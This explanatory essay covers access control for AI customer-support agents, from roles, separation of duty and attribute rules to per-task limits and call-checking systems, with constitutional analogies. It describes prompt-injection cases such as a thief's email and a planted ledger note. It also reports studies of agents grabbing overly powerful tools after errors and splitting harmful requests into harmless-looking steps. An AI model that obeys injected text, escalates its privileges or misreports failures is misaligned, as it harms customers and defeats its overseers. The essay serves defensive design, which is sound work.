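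Someone must then choose the right role for each ticket. The bank could update its roles overnight because people rarely change jobs during the day, but the agent's role has to be chosen every few minutes. If the agent chooses, an email that can get it to issue a refund can probably also get it to activate the role that allows the refund. A separate program could choose based on the ticket's details, but the retailer would have to write that program and trust those details. The easiest solution is to activate all 24 roles at once, but this gives the agent the same permissions as one very broad role.

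Teams often start with a broad role. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a general "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. When the work grows to include fixing the problems it finds, the agent also needs write access, and the team grants a broader role than it intended instead of redesigning the original one. Other teams grant owner or administrator rights to get a pilot running and never reduce them. According to Surapani and colleagues, an agent's flexibility creates a similar temptation, since developers who cannot predict which tools it will need may provide all of them at the start.

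### Rules that keep duties apart

RBAC has its own way of preventing dangerous combinations, called separation of duty. Simon and Zurko's *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (1997) collects the versions that other researchers had proposed and adds a new one. The table applies these versions to refunds and payout changes.

| Version | What the rule forbids | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|
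| Static | One person ever holding both roles | A clerk who issues refunds can never change payout accounts |
| Simple dynamic | One person activating both roles at the same time | A clerk may do both jobs, but must leave one role before taking up the other |
| Object-based | Acting again on something one has already acted on | A clerk who has approved a return can do nothing further to that order |
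| Operational | Roles that together cover every step of a task | A clerk's roles must leave out at least one step of paying a refund to a new account |
| History-based | One person taking every step of a task on the same object | A clerk may change one customer's account and refund another customer, but not do both for the same customer |

Simon and Zurko considered the static version too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles. They preferred the history-based version, which they had added themselves, because it permits everything except the combination that enables fraud. It also works best against the thief's request, since an agent that had entered a new account for a customer could not then send that customer a refund. However, the system must record who did what to which object, and the two kinds of exclusion in the RBAC standard, static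 and simple dynamic, do not use such a record.

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007), in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, separate what an organisation wants from the rules it uses to get it. What it wants is a policy, which they write as

ssod({*p*₁, …, *pₙ*}, *k*), with 1 < *k* ≤ *n*

This means that a task needs *n* permissions and that no group of fewer than *k* users may together hold them all. The retailer's policy would be ssod({issue refund, change payout account}, 2). Systems usually enforce such a policy by constraining roles, for example by not allowing any user to hold both of two named roles.

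Their example policy requires at least three people to carry out the four steps of a purchase: ordering goods, recording the invoice, checking the delivery and authorising payment. Alice can check deliveries and authorise payments, while Bob can order goods and record invoices. Neither can complete the purchase alone, but together they can, which violates the policy. Checking each person's permissions separately would not reveal the violation.

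The number of groups to check grows quickly as *k* increases. When *k* is 2, a program only has to check each user. When *k* is 3, it may have to check every pair, and an organisation with 40,000 users, like the bank, has about 800 million pairs. When *k* is 4, there are more than 10 trillion groups of three. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri proved that the general problem is coNP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

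Constraints on roles are much easier to check, because a program can examine one user at a time. But someone also has to show that the constraints enforce the policy, and that problem is coNP-complete too, even when the policy requires only two users and each constraint excludes just one pair of roles. Standard search programs can often solve it in practice, and a retailer with a few dozen users and roles should be able to solve it. Role explosion still makes the constraints harder to write, because 24 roles form 276 pairs that might need excluding, and 48 roles form 1,128. Moving to a newer model may not help. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for next-generation access control, and found that real examples of mutually exclusive attributes came close to the worst case for their algorithm.

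No constraint on roles can enforce separation of duty if a single role contains every permission the task needs, because anyone who holds that role can complete the task alone. A team that gives its agent one broad role therefore also loses the use of RBAC's separation-of-duty rules.

### One agent is one user

Suppose the retailer splits the broad role into two, one for refunds and one for payout changes, with a static rule that no user may hold both. The agent gets the refund role. The thief's email now fails because the agent cannot enter the new account. But an honest customer's request to use a new bank account also fails, unless somebody else holds the payout role and learns of the request. The rule does not require anybody to hold that role, so a company in which nobody can change payout accounts still complies. RBAC can stop one user from holding both roles, but the retailer has to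 find someone to hold the payout role and give that person a way to see and act on the request.

A simple dynamic rule, which only stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session, would offer even less protection. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri point out that a user can do the first half of a task in one role, end the session, and open another in the second role. They conclude that such rules support least privilege, by limiting what a user can do at any one time, but do not enforce separation of duty. A clerk who switched roles to commit fraud would have to do so deliberately, whereas an agent that opens a new session for each step would bypass the rule during normal work.

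Static rules can fail in a similar way when assignments change. In another of the paper's examples, Bob orders some goods, loses the permission to order, and then gains the permission to authorise payments. He can then authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. This might happen occasionally in a company where people change jobs every few years, but it could happen many times a day with an agent whose role changes with each ticket. To prevent this, the retailer would have to keep a history for each customer or finish any open transactions before changing the agent's role.

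Registering a sub-agent as a new user with the payout role would satisfy the static rule, since each user would hold only one role. But the main agent could still get both steps done, much as it could if it started its own checker. Simon and Zurko described the general problem in 1997, for people with several accounts. They wanted administrators to be able to group all the principals that belong to one user, because duties have to be separate between users and "not just principals". For the retailer, this means counting the agent and everything it can start as one user.

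Finally, the policy protects only the permissions that someone has listed. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri assume, for simplicity, that holding one permission never implies another. This is false for the retailer's spreadsheet, because anyone who can edit it can also change payout accounts, so the policy would have to list both permissions.

### How much excess privilege agents have

Excess privilege was common long before AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, a 2026 paper on agents that request authority as they need it, cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub. Excess permissions persist partly because the people who hold them mostly never use them, so the excess causes little visible trouble. Evidence suggests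 that agents use excess permissions more readily.

Some of the excess comes from the tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools, which run as programs called servers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the code of 2,562 such servers. Of these, 1,438 used network functions, 1,237 used system functions, such as starting other programs, and 613 used functions for reading or writing files. Many servers have good reasons for these calls, and the scan did not compare them with what any task required. But a tool's name may reveal little about what the tool can do. One server for publishing blog posts could run commands on the user's machine and copy files without restriction. A role that allows an agent to "publish a post" through that server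 could also expose those abilities.

The agents' own choices add to this, as *ToolPrivBench* showed. Each of its scenarios offers three ordinary tools, any of which is enough, and three stronger ones. In one, the agent must record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel form, which notifies people and keeps a log, or write directly to the employee database. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* reports that six of eleven models took a stronger tool too early in more than 30% of the scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

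GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed. When Parkinson and colleagues ran two of the smaller models without temporary errors, the models used a stronger tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. With temporary errors, they turned to one too early in 56.6% and 63.4%. The retailer's agent may therefore be most likely to try a stronger tool during an outage in the refund system.

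Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop it from choosing overly powerful tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested two models before and after such training. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of choosing overly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Training aimed at privilege worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. Caution can also leave tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a stronger tool too early in only 1.5% of Parkinson and colleagues' scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of them. When it failed, it had usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported that they had all failed.

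These tests used simulated tools, and newer models may choose better. But a role-based check would have allowed every bad choice, because the agents had permission to use all six tools. The retailer can remove a tool that no ticket requires, but a tool that only some tickets require is a harder problem. *SkillScope* (2026), which describes a system for limiting the packages of instructions and code that agents load, similarly notes that an action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another.

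In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) estimates how much roles alone limit an agent's access. The study used 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments, and 15 permissions weighted by risk. A fixed role for each department removed 27.9% of the weighted total compared with granting all 15 permissions. Adding a program that predicted the necessary permissions from the text of each task raised this to 84.4%. That figure includes permissions the program removed by mistake, and about a fifth of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan argues that organisations gave people roles because nobody could set their access afresh for each task, whereas an agent's tasks usually arrive as text that a program can read.

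A retailer could measure how much unnecessary access its agent has without waiting for an attack. *Ajar* (2026) tests an agent's safeguards on calls the agent never made. It records the share of unnecessary calls the safeguards would allow, weighted by harm, and the share of necessary calls they would allow. If a customer only wants to know where a parcel is, the retailer might test a call to issue a $500 refund and another to add a new payout account. The broad role would allow both. The program would need information about the customer's request to refuse them.

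## Adding attributes and limits for each task

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) lets a program use such information. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), which NIST published for US federal agencies, gives the example of a hospital rule that lets nurse practitioners in cardiology read heart patients' records. When the hospital hires another nurse practitioner, it only has to record her job and department, without changing the rule or the patients' records.

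### One refund, step by step

Suppose the agent wants to refund $35 for a broken lamp. In the arrangement that Hu and colleagues describe, the request goes through four steps:

1. The agent requests the refund, and a program called the policy enforcement point holds the call before it reaches the payment service.
2. A policy information point fetches the attributes that the rule needs, such as the age of the order.
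3. A policy decision point evaluates the rule against those attributes and returns a decision.
4. The enforcement point either passes the call to the payment service or refuses it.

The retailer's rule might read:

> The agent may refund an order without approval if:
> - the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket,
> - the order is less than 30 days old and nobody has disputed it,
> - this refund and all earlier refunds on the order total $50 or less, and
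> - the money goes to a payout account that was on file when the customer placed the order.

The condition on earlier refunds stops the agent from paying out $500 in ten instalments. The condition on the payout account stops the thief, because the agent cannot send money to an account it has just entered. It also stops an honest customer who has changed banks, so a clerk would have to handle that refund. Both conditions depend on what happened before the call, which ABAC can take into account only if the retailer records it and makes it available as an attribute.

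### Splitting the conditions between roles and rules

Rules can multiply just as roles do. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) describes the worst case, in which an organisation treats every combination of attributes differently. With *n* yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten attributes could require 1,024 roles or 1,024 rules.

They recommend a combination of the two. Attributes that rarely change, such as a person's position or office, go into the roles, and attributes that change often, such as the time of day, go into the rules. If four of the ten attributes rarely change, the organisation needs at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules. In any session, the user then has the permissions

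*P* ∩ *R*

where *P* is the set of permissions that the active roles carry and *R* is the set that the rules allow in the circumstances. A permission has to be in both sets.

The retailer can split its 24 roles in the same way. A ticket's region and the class of data it needs usually stay the same until someone closes it, so these can define 3 × 2 = 6 roles. The size of the refund and the state of the ticket can change from one call to the next, so the rules handle these in 2 × 2 = 4 cases. The agent might make small refunds on open tickets alone, need a clerk for large refunds on open tickets and small ones on disputed tickets, and have no way to make large refunds on disputed tickets. If the retailer also checks whether customers have confirmed their identity, it needs eight cases but still only six roles, while using roles alone would require 48.

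The number of cases stays small only if the two groups of conditions are independent. If each region had its own refund limits, the rules would also have to include the region, and the four cases would become 12.

Kuhn and colleagues also warned that ABAC alone is easy to set up, but finding out everything one user can do may mean running a large set of rules in the exact order the system applies them. They thought this could make it impossible to determine how much risk a given job carries. A manager who asks whether the retailer's agent can ever refund $500 might get a different answer for every order.

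In their combined design, rules can remove permissions that a role grants but cannot add any. The roles therefore show the most the agent could be permitted to do, whatever the rules contain. If the retailer leaves permission to edit the log out of all six roles, no later mistake in a rule can grant it. This makes the design less flexible, because no rule can help with a legitimate ticket that needs something outside the role. They also describe a version that treats the role as just one more attribute, which again makes it hard to work out the agent's total permissions.

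### Limits that shrink during a task

Even a narrow role includes the permissions for every ticket of a given kind, but the agent needs only some of them for any one ticket. In *The Agent Access Model*, published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare in August 2026, Silverlock proposes a separate limit for each task. The limit can shrink while the agent works but cannot grow.

Someone writes one template for each kind of task, however often the agent performs it. When a task begins, a program compares the template with the authority of whoever started the task and of the agent itself, and keeps only what all three allow. It then applies any restrictions set by the owners of the data. Silverlock calls the result the capability ceiling. The agent receives a credential that expires when the task ends, and the program around the model, known as the harness, holds the key needed to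 use it. Nobody can raise the ceiling during the task, even by approving a request, so an agent that needs more authority needs a new task.

Within the ceiling, the Trust Ratchet removes capabilities after certain events, mainly to prevent data leaks. When a tool returns protected data, the harness withholds it from the model until the harness and the network controls have all switched to the tighter limits, stopped any work that relied on the old ones and confirmed the change.

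Silverlock illustrates this with an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night. It fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. It can also open a support case with the processor if something goes wrong. All these actions are within its ceiling, which lasts ten minutes.

The agent starts by fetching the report, which the company's policy treats as protected. Before the model sees the report, the harness and the network controls close the agent's connections to the processor, including the one for support cases. The agent can still read the two ledgers and post its summary. In one ledger, an attacker has left a note telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries, the harness blocks it, although it would have allowed a support case before the agent fetched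 the report. If the agent tries to connect to the processor directly, the network controls block that too.

The attacker might then try to smuggle the account history out in the summary. To prevent this, the summary has a fixed format that allows statuses and totals but no free text, and it can go only to the finance channel.

The Agent Access Model is a design, and Silverlock reports no measurements of how well it works. He acknowledges that data could still leak through a compromised destination, an output format that allows too much, or a route that bypasses the controls. The model also assumes that each task runs under a single authority. If Alice is allowed to see revenue figures but Bob isn't, an agent that serves both could prepare an answer for Alice, store it and later give it to Bob. Silverlock regards this as an open problem.

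All three of the retailer's earlier designs let the agent read a customer's record and email it to a stranger. The retailer could use the ratchet so that once the agent had opened a record, it could write only to that customer, at the address on file. But a support reply needs free text, so it could still contain another customer's details if the agent had seen them. The retailer should also limit each task to one customer's records.

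### Three systems that check each call

Researchers have built and tested several systems that apply rules to each tool call. Most of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads during everyday tasks. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a language model to write a policy for each task. The policy lists the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may use, and the system refuses everything else. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical statements, then determines whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If so, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. Between approvals, the policies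 therefore satisfy

*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list turns out to require a Slack message, so the policy has to expand. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages to that user only. An injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger would require another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

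*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses a graph to track how information moves between the user, agents, tools and databases involved in a request. Labels on each tool show, for example, whether its results come from an unfiltered outside source and how sensitive its actions are. One rule blocks a sensitive action if unfiltered outside information has reached the agent earlier in the same request, even if the action would be acceptable alone. Unlike Progent, SEAgent allows any call that no rule covers.

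Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, use a language model to fill in five attributes for each call, and a fixed set of rules to decide whether to allow it. The attributes are:

- whether the user wants an action or only a conversation
- how clear the request is
- how risky the action is
- whether the tool serves the user's goal
- whether the request justifies the arguments

In one example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, but a note in her transaction history contains an instruction to pay Eve instead. Using the payment tool serves Alice's goal, but nothing in her request justifies paying Eve, so the rules block the payment. The agent can then try again with Bob's account.

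| System and attack test | Attack success before | After | Ordinary work before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Baseline | Similar |
| Progent, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% | Baseline | Similar |
| SEAgent, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0% | 72.97% of tool calls correct | 68.29% |
| MetaPermit with Qwen3-235B, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 26.49% | 0% | 62.37% of tasks completed | 50.13% |
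| MetaPermit with MiniMax-M2.7, same tests | 2.85% | 0.08% | 62.77% of tasks completed | 53.92% |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the models and tests differed. Ji and colleagues, for example, measured ordinary work on a separate benchmark, API-Bank. The 0.08% for MetaPermit comes from six cases in which the model mentioned the attacker's target in its reasoning but made no malicious call.

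MetaPermit's average results combine very different results for different kinds of work. With Qwen3-235B, completion of office tasks rose from 65.18% to 77.11%, but completion of shopping tasks fell from 45.11% to 9.33%. The shopping tasks come from AgentDyn, whose tasks are open-ended and sometimes require the agent to follow useful instructions from third parties. A support desk's work is more like these tasks than like the office tasks, so the retailer should expect a larger loss than the average suggests.

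Progent's low attack rates do not depend on careful approvals. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. When they froze the policy after its first version, attack success on AgentDojo was 2.5%. Most of the protection therefore came from the model working out at the start which calls the task needed. When a person reviewed the policies, attack success fell to zero, but that test assumed a reviewer alert enough to reject a malicious address. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have few to read.

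Progent and MetaPermit both trust the user's request and distrust what the agent reads afterwards. This is a problem for the retailer because the request at the support desk is the customer's email, and the customer may be a thief. The benchmarks largely avoid this problem. A model writing a policy from a thief's email would probably include the payout tool, because the thief asks for a new payout account. The retailer should instead start each task from its own instruction, such as "handle this refund ticket", and have the agent fetch the email with a tool. Under Progent, changing the payout account would then expand the policy and need approval.

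SEAgent has the opposite difficulty. A customer's email is unfiltered outside information and a refund is a sensitive action, so the rule described above would block every refund a customer requested by email. SEAgent can ask a person instead of blocking the call, but a clerk would then have to review each of these refunds. The retailer would need a narrower rule, perhaps one that applies only when an email leads to a change of payout account.

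### Harm that builds up over permitted steps

Checking each call separately can miss harm that comes from several calls together. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that this would remain a problem even if nobody could trick an agent with injected text. For example, two agents might each read a different dataset and a third might combine them into an answer the user has no right to see, even though each agent had permission for its own step. Tallam cites an attack that exploits this by splitting a request into subtasks that each look harmless, which succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 business scenarios.

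Keeping a record of earlier steps helps considerably. Tallam also cites a system that records how tool calls, results and messages depend on one another, and checks each new action against that record. The system raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%. SEAgent's graph and the Trust Ratchet work on the same principle, and either could stop an agent that has read private data from sending it to a stranger.

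The record has to contain the right information, though. SEAgent's rules can refer to labels, paths through the graph and patterns in a call's arguments, but they cannot add up amounts, so they would not flag ten refunds of $50 on one order. The running total in the retailer's rule would flag those refunds but not a leaked customer record, so the retailer needs both kinds of check.

A limit can also fail when requests arrive at the same time. Suppose the agent requests two $40 refunds on the same order at once. If the program checks both before recording either, each appears to be the first, and the customer receives $80. Silverlock's design avoids a similar problem by making changes to the task's limits one at a time. The retailer could handle its totals the same way, reserving the amount of each refund before checking the next.

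Limits for each task also reset when a new task begins. A thief who had taken over 20 customers' accounts could open 20 tickets and claim $50 on each, for a total of $1,000, without exceeding the limit for any task or order. To catch this, the retailer has to track some totals across tasks, such as the amount the agent refunds in a day or the number of customers who share a payout account.

Such totals detect only the patterns someone thought to count. Information is particularly hard to limit this way, because facts that are harmless separately can reveal something when combined. In another study Tallam describes, agents with web search linked anonymous interviews to named people by splitting the task into searches that each looked harmless. A limit on the number of searches might have slowed the agents, but it would also have slowed ordinary research.

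### Who supplies the rules and the facts

Someone has to turn the organisation's policies into rules that a program can apply. Hu and colleagues warn that policies in ordinary language can be ambiguous and hard to translate. If the retailer promises "a prompt refund for damaged goods", the person writing the rule has to decide what counts as damage, what evidence is enough and how long a customer can wait before complaining.

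The systems reduce this work in different ways. Progent has a model write the rules for each task, although Shi and colleagues reduced attack success on Agent Security Bench to zero only with rules that people wrote. MetaPermit uses the same small set of rules for every task. SEAgent needed only four rules in its tests, but it also needed labels for every tool, including 74 for AgentDojo. Ji and colleagues had a model propose these labels and people correct them.

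Labelling can also require difficult judgements. SEAgent's only two false alarms on API-Bank occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would prevent the false alarms, but it would also let through text written by an attacker, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

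Silverlock proposes using records of past tasks to improve the templates. If an agent never uses a permission, a program can suggest removing it, and if a refusal repeatedly prevents legitimate work, the program can suggest allowing the action. A person decides whether to accept each suggestion, and the agent should have no say. Any change affects only future tasks. Silverlock warns that both patterns are weak evidence, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency.

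Access rules can still produce wrong decisions if the attributes they use are inaccurate. Hu and colleagues recommend that each attribute come from whoever has authority over it, such as human resources for an employee's name and the security office for a clearance. The retailer can take the date and value of an order from its payment records, which an email cannot alter. It should not rely on the agent to report whether a customer has confirmed a new bank account.

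MetaPermit shows how much can depend on a model's judgement of the facts. Ma and colleagues ran 50 requests 20 times each, with identical inputs. The five attributes were the same in all 20 runs for only 6% of the requests. The final decision was more stable, because different attributes can lead to the same decision, but it was the same in all 20 runs for only 42% of requests, compared with 32% when a model gave the decision directly. The fixed rules always produce the same decision from the same attributes, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rules cannot check whether the attributes are correct.

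The test of deliberate deception was more encouraging. Ma and colleagues gave the system 95 malicious calls, along with text that revealed the rules and listed the attributes the model should report. The text changed the model's assessment of risk in 16.8% of the calls, but the system refused all 95 because the tools or arguments still did not match the user's request. However, an attacker who writes the request can make the tools and arguments match it.

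Keeping track of earlier steps does not solve this problem. The retailer can have a perfect record of a customer's claim that a lamp arrived broken and still not know whether it did. If the lamp costs $35, it may be cheaper to accept such claims up to a total limit. But before changing a payout account, the retailer needs to know whether the real customer asked for the change, and its records won't show that until someone contacts the customer.

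## What makes divided government limit power

Requiring a clerk to contact the customer and agree before a new payout account takes effect may still achieve little. The clerk might approve every request to keep the queue short, or answer to a manager who wants it short, or somebody else might switch off the confirmation step. Similarly, the American states' constitutions divided power after independence, but in several states the legislature took most of it anyway.

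### Why written boundaries failed

Virginia's constitution required the three departments of government to stay separate. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison quotes Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, on how the legislature came to dominate the other two. Judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some depended on it to keep their posts, so they were unlikely to resist if it took over their powers. If they did resist, the legislature could put its decision into a law that bound them. It had already decided disputes that belonged in court, and it was getting used to directing the executive. Jefferson did not think that sharing this power among many legislators made it less oppressive, since "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one".

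Madison's other example was Pennsylvania, where a council met in 1783 and 1784 to check whether the branches had followed the constitution. It found that the legislature had passed many bills without first printing them for the public, changed judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed, and decided cases that belonged to the courts. Madison concluded that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", could not hold back a powerful branch. He argued that each branch also needed some control over the others, so their powers had to overlap.

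An approval rule that exists only in the agent's instructions is a parchment barrier too, so the payment system has to enforce it.

Madison feared the legislature most, partly because its powers were broad and hard to define. It could hide an encroachment inside a complicated measure, whereas an encroachment by the executive, whose powers were narrower, would be obvious at once. An agent's tools differ in the same way. A payment to the wrong account stands out in the records of a refund tool, but a command line has so many uses that a reviewer may not recognise a harmful command.

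Pennsylvania's executive had broken the constitution too, although often because of the war or with the legislature's approval. Unlike the executives of other states, it was a large council, and Madison thought its members took more risks because none felt individually responsible. A retailer could repeat this mistake by having three clerks approve each payout change without holding any of them responsible for it.

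### Means and motives

In *The Federalist 51*, Madison argued that each department of government should have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. They should also depend on the others as little as possible for their pay. Without independence in pay, he thought, any other independence would exist in name only.

Officials also need the means to resist encroachment and a personal reason to use them. Madison wrote, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." An official who enjoys the powers of an office will defend them, and this protects the public even if the official cares little about the public.

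He allowed an exception for judges. Their work requires special qualifications, so the method of choosing them should mainly select for those. They also hold office permanently, so they would soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. This exception matters for a company because it cannot easily find a checker it did not appoint, but it can make the one it appoints hard to dismiss.

Madison also doubted that an absolute veto was enough to protect the executive, who might not be firm enough to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested connecting the executive with the weaker chamber of the legislature, so that part of the stronger branch would help defend the executive. Similarly, a junior clerk who can refuse any request will probably stop refusing if the support team complains each time and nobody senior backs the clerk.

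### Who proposes and who must agree

Persson, Roland and Tabellini formalized part of this argument in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997). Politicians in their model want to keep public money for themselves, and voters can punish them only by voting them out. Checks and balances help because the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests but must agree on policy. In a companion paper, they warn that a badly designed division of powers can harm voters by creating a "common pool", from which each body takes without regard to the cost to everyone else.

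A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a government collects 100 a year and a single ruler can keep any part of it. The ruler values money next year at 0.8 times its value today. Voters promise to re-elect the ruler every year in return for taking no more than *r*. The ruler can accept, which is worth

*r* + 0.8*r* + 0.64*r* + … = *r* / (1 − 0.8) = 5*r*

or take all 100 now and lose office. The promise works only if 5*r* is at least 100, so voters have to tolerate an annual loss of 20.

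Now suppose there are two bodies, and each can spend public money without the other's consent. If both keep to the limit, each takes *r* a year. Either can instead grab everything the other leaves, which is 100 − *r*, and then lose office. Voters therefore need

5*r* ≥ 100 − *r*

which gives *r* = 16.7 for each body and 33.3 for the two together. Voters do worse than under one ruler because they have to reward two bodies for restraint, while each body can still reach most of the money.

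In a third arrangement, the executive proposes the total that officials may keep, and the legislature must agree to it. The legislature then divides the total, but the law guarantees each body 5. Voters re-elect both bodies if the total is no more than 10. If the executive proposed 100, the legislature would keep 95, and the executive would get only 5 and then lose office. The executive does better to propose 10, because it then gets 5 every year, which is worth 25. The legislature would like a larger total but cannot propose one.

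| Arrangement | Officials take | Voters keep |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 20 | 80 |
| Two bodies that can each spend alone | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Executive proposes the total, legislature agrees and divides it | 10 | 90 |

The 10 in the last row is the sum of the two guaranteed payments, so the size of the improvement depends on the numbers in the example. The common-pool result is more general, because two bodies that can each spend alone take more than a single ruler would as long as officials put any value on the future.

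The third arrangement would fail if the two bodies could make a binding deal. If they agreed to take 100 and split it evenly, each would get 50, twice the 25 it gets by staying within the limit. *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1996), an earlier version of the companion paper, notes that parliamentary democracies need to appoint governments under rules that prevent such collusion.

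A retailer can apply the same idea to its refund budget. The support team benefits from generous refunds, because they make customers happy and close tickets. If finance sets the monthly total and the support team decides which customers get refunds, finance has no reason to inflate the total. If two teams could each pay refunds from the same account without limit, neither would have much reason to save money for the other.

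Persson and colleagues also found that dividing power can help voters learn what officials know. It could similarly help the retailer learn about its agent. If the agent reports that a customer confirmed a new account and the clerk's phone call finds that the customer did not, the retailer stops the payment and learns that it can't trust the agent's reports.

### The record of actual governments

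Testa's *Bicameralism* reviews research on legislatures with two chambers, which about a third of the world's countries have. In theory, a lobby that wants to buy a new law has to pay members of both chambers. But if both chambers represent the same voters, simple models of voting predict no benefit from the second. A retailer should likewise expect little benefit from a second agent with the same instructions, information and manager as the first.

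Testa compared corruption across countries and found that having a second chamber is associated with better accountability, but less strongly when the chambers are far apart ideologically. She suggests that ideological divisions make it easier for lobbies to win the chambers over on questions of money. She also cites a study that found smaller budget deficits where the chambers differed more. Opposed interests therefore seem to help with some problems and worsen others, a more complicated picture than Madison's.

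Other studies count every body that can block a law, including second chambers. Taxes, labour law and budgets change more slowly where there are more of these bodies. This suggests that formal checks constrain governments, though not that they block the right changes. Testa's review reports the direction of these relationships but not their size, so a retailer can't use it to estimate how much a second approver would reduce losses.

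It is also hard to show that the constitutional rules caused the results. For example, small states in a federation often have more upper-chamber seats per person and receive more public money per person. Testa cites work showing that economies of scale, rather than the extra seats, explain a substantial part of the difference in funding. A small state has to spread the cost of a road or an office over fewer people.

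The best evidence would come from countries that changed their rules, but such changes are rare. Persson and Tabellini count only two important reforms of electoral systems among 60 democracies between 1960 and 1990. Most studies therefore have to compare countries that also differ in wealth, history and much else.

Countries that keep their checks may also differ from those that drop them. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) cites three countries whose voters approved constitutions that strengthened the president: Venezuela in 1999 with 72% of the vote, Ecuador in 2008 with 64% and Bolivia in 2009 with 61%.

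Acemoglu and colleagues argue that checks can make politicians cheaper to bribe. A president who can already take plenty of public money has little use for a bribe. When the legislature limits this, the president gets less from office, so a rich elite can buy the president's support for less. Poor voters who expect such bribery may accept a president who takes some money but also redistributes income to them. Acemoglu and colleagues support this with case studies in which reformers complained that an oligarchy controlled the legislature, although the presidents did not explicitly argue in their speeches that checks make bribery cheaper.

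The theory has little bearing on a program that has no use for money, but its claim that people keep or discard checks according to their interests applies to companies as much as to countries. A retailer whose clerk delays honest customers will be tempted to remove the clerk's veto, and can do so without a public vote.

### One agency with several jobs

A support desk resembles an administrative agency more than a national government. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, makes rules, investigates companies it suspects of breaking the law and decides some of the resulting cases. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets federal agencies combine these functions but requires different people to perform some of them.

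Under 5 U.S.C. 554(d), which applies to formal hearings, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or any factually related one, or advise on the decision, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings. The official who hears the evidence may not work under the investigators or prosecutors and may not privately consult anyone about a disputed fact.

Each of these rules applies at the refund desk. The agent that handled a ticket should not also write the clerk's recommendation. It can act as a witness by giving the clerk its account of the customer's request alongside the original email and the order record. It should have no private channel to the clerk, so the retailer can later see everything that influenced the decision. The clerk should not report to the manager whose results depend on how fast the agent closes tickets.

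The Act contains exceptions for initial licences, for some cases about public utilities and for the heads of the agency. The last exception matters most here because the commissioners who head an agency can vote to bring a case and later vote on its outcome, so the separation applies only to the staff. A retailer has the same gap, because its chief executive can overrule both the support team and the clerk.

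In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court considered whether the Constitution requires more separation than this. Wisconsin's medical licensing board had investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions, and then planned a hearing where it would itself decide whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that combining investigation and judgment does not by itself violate due process.

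The Court presumed that the board's members were honest. To overcome that presumption, a challenger must show that the combination creates too great a risk of actual bias, given realistic assumptions about human psychology. The Court also noted that judges often find enough evidence to issue an arrest warrant and later preside at the trial. Whether there are grounds for a charge and whether the charge is true are different questions, and a fair person may answer them differently.

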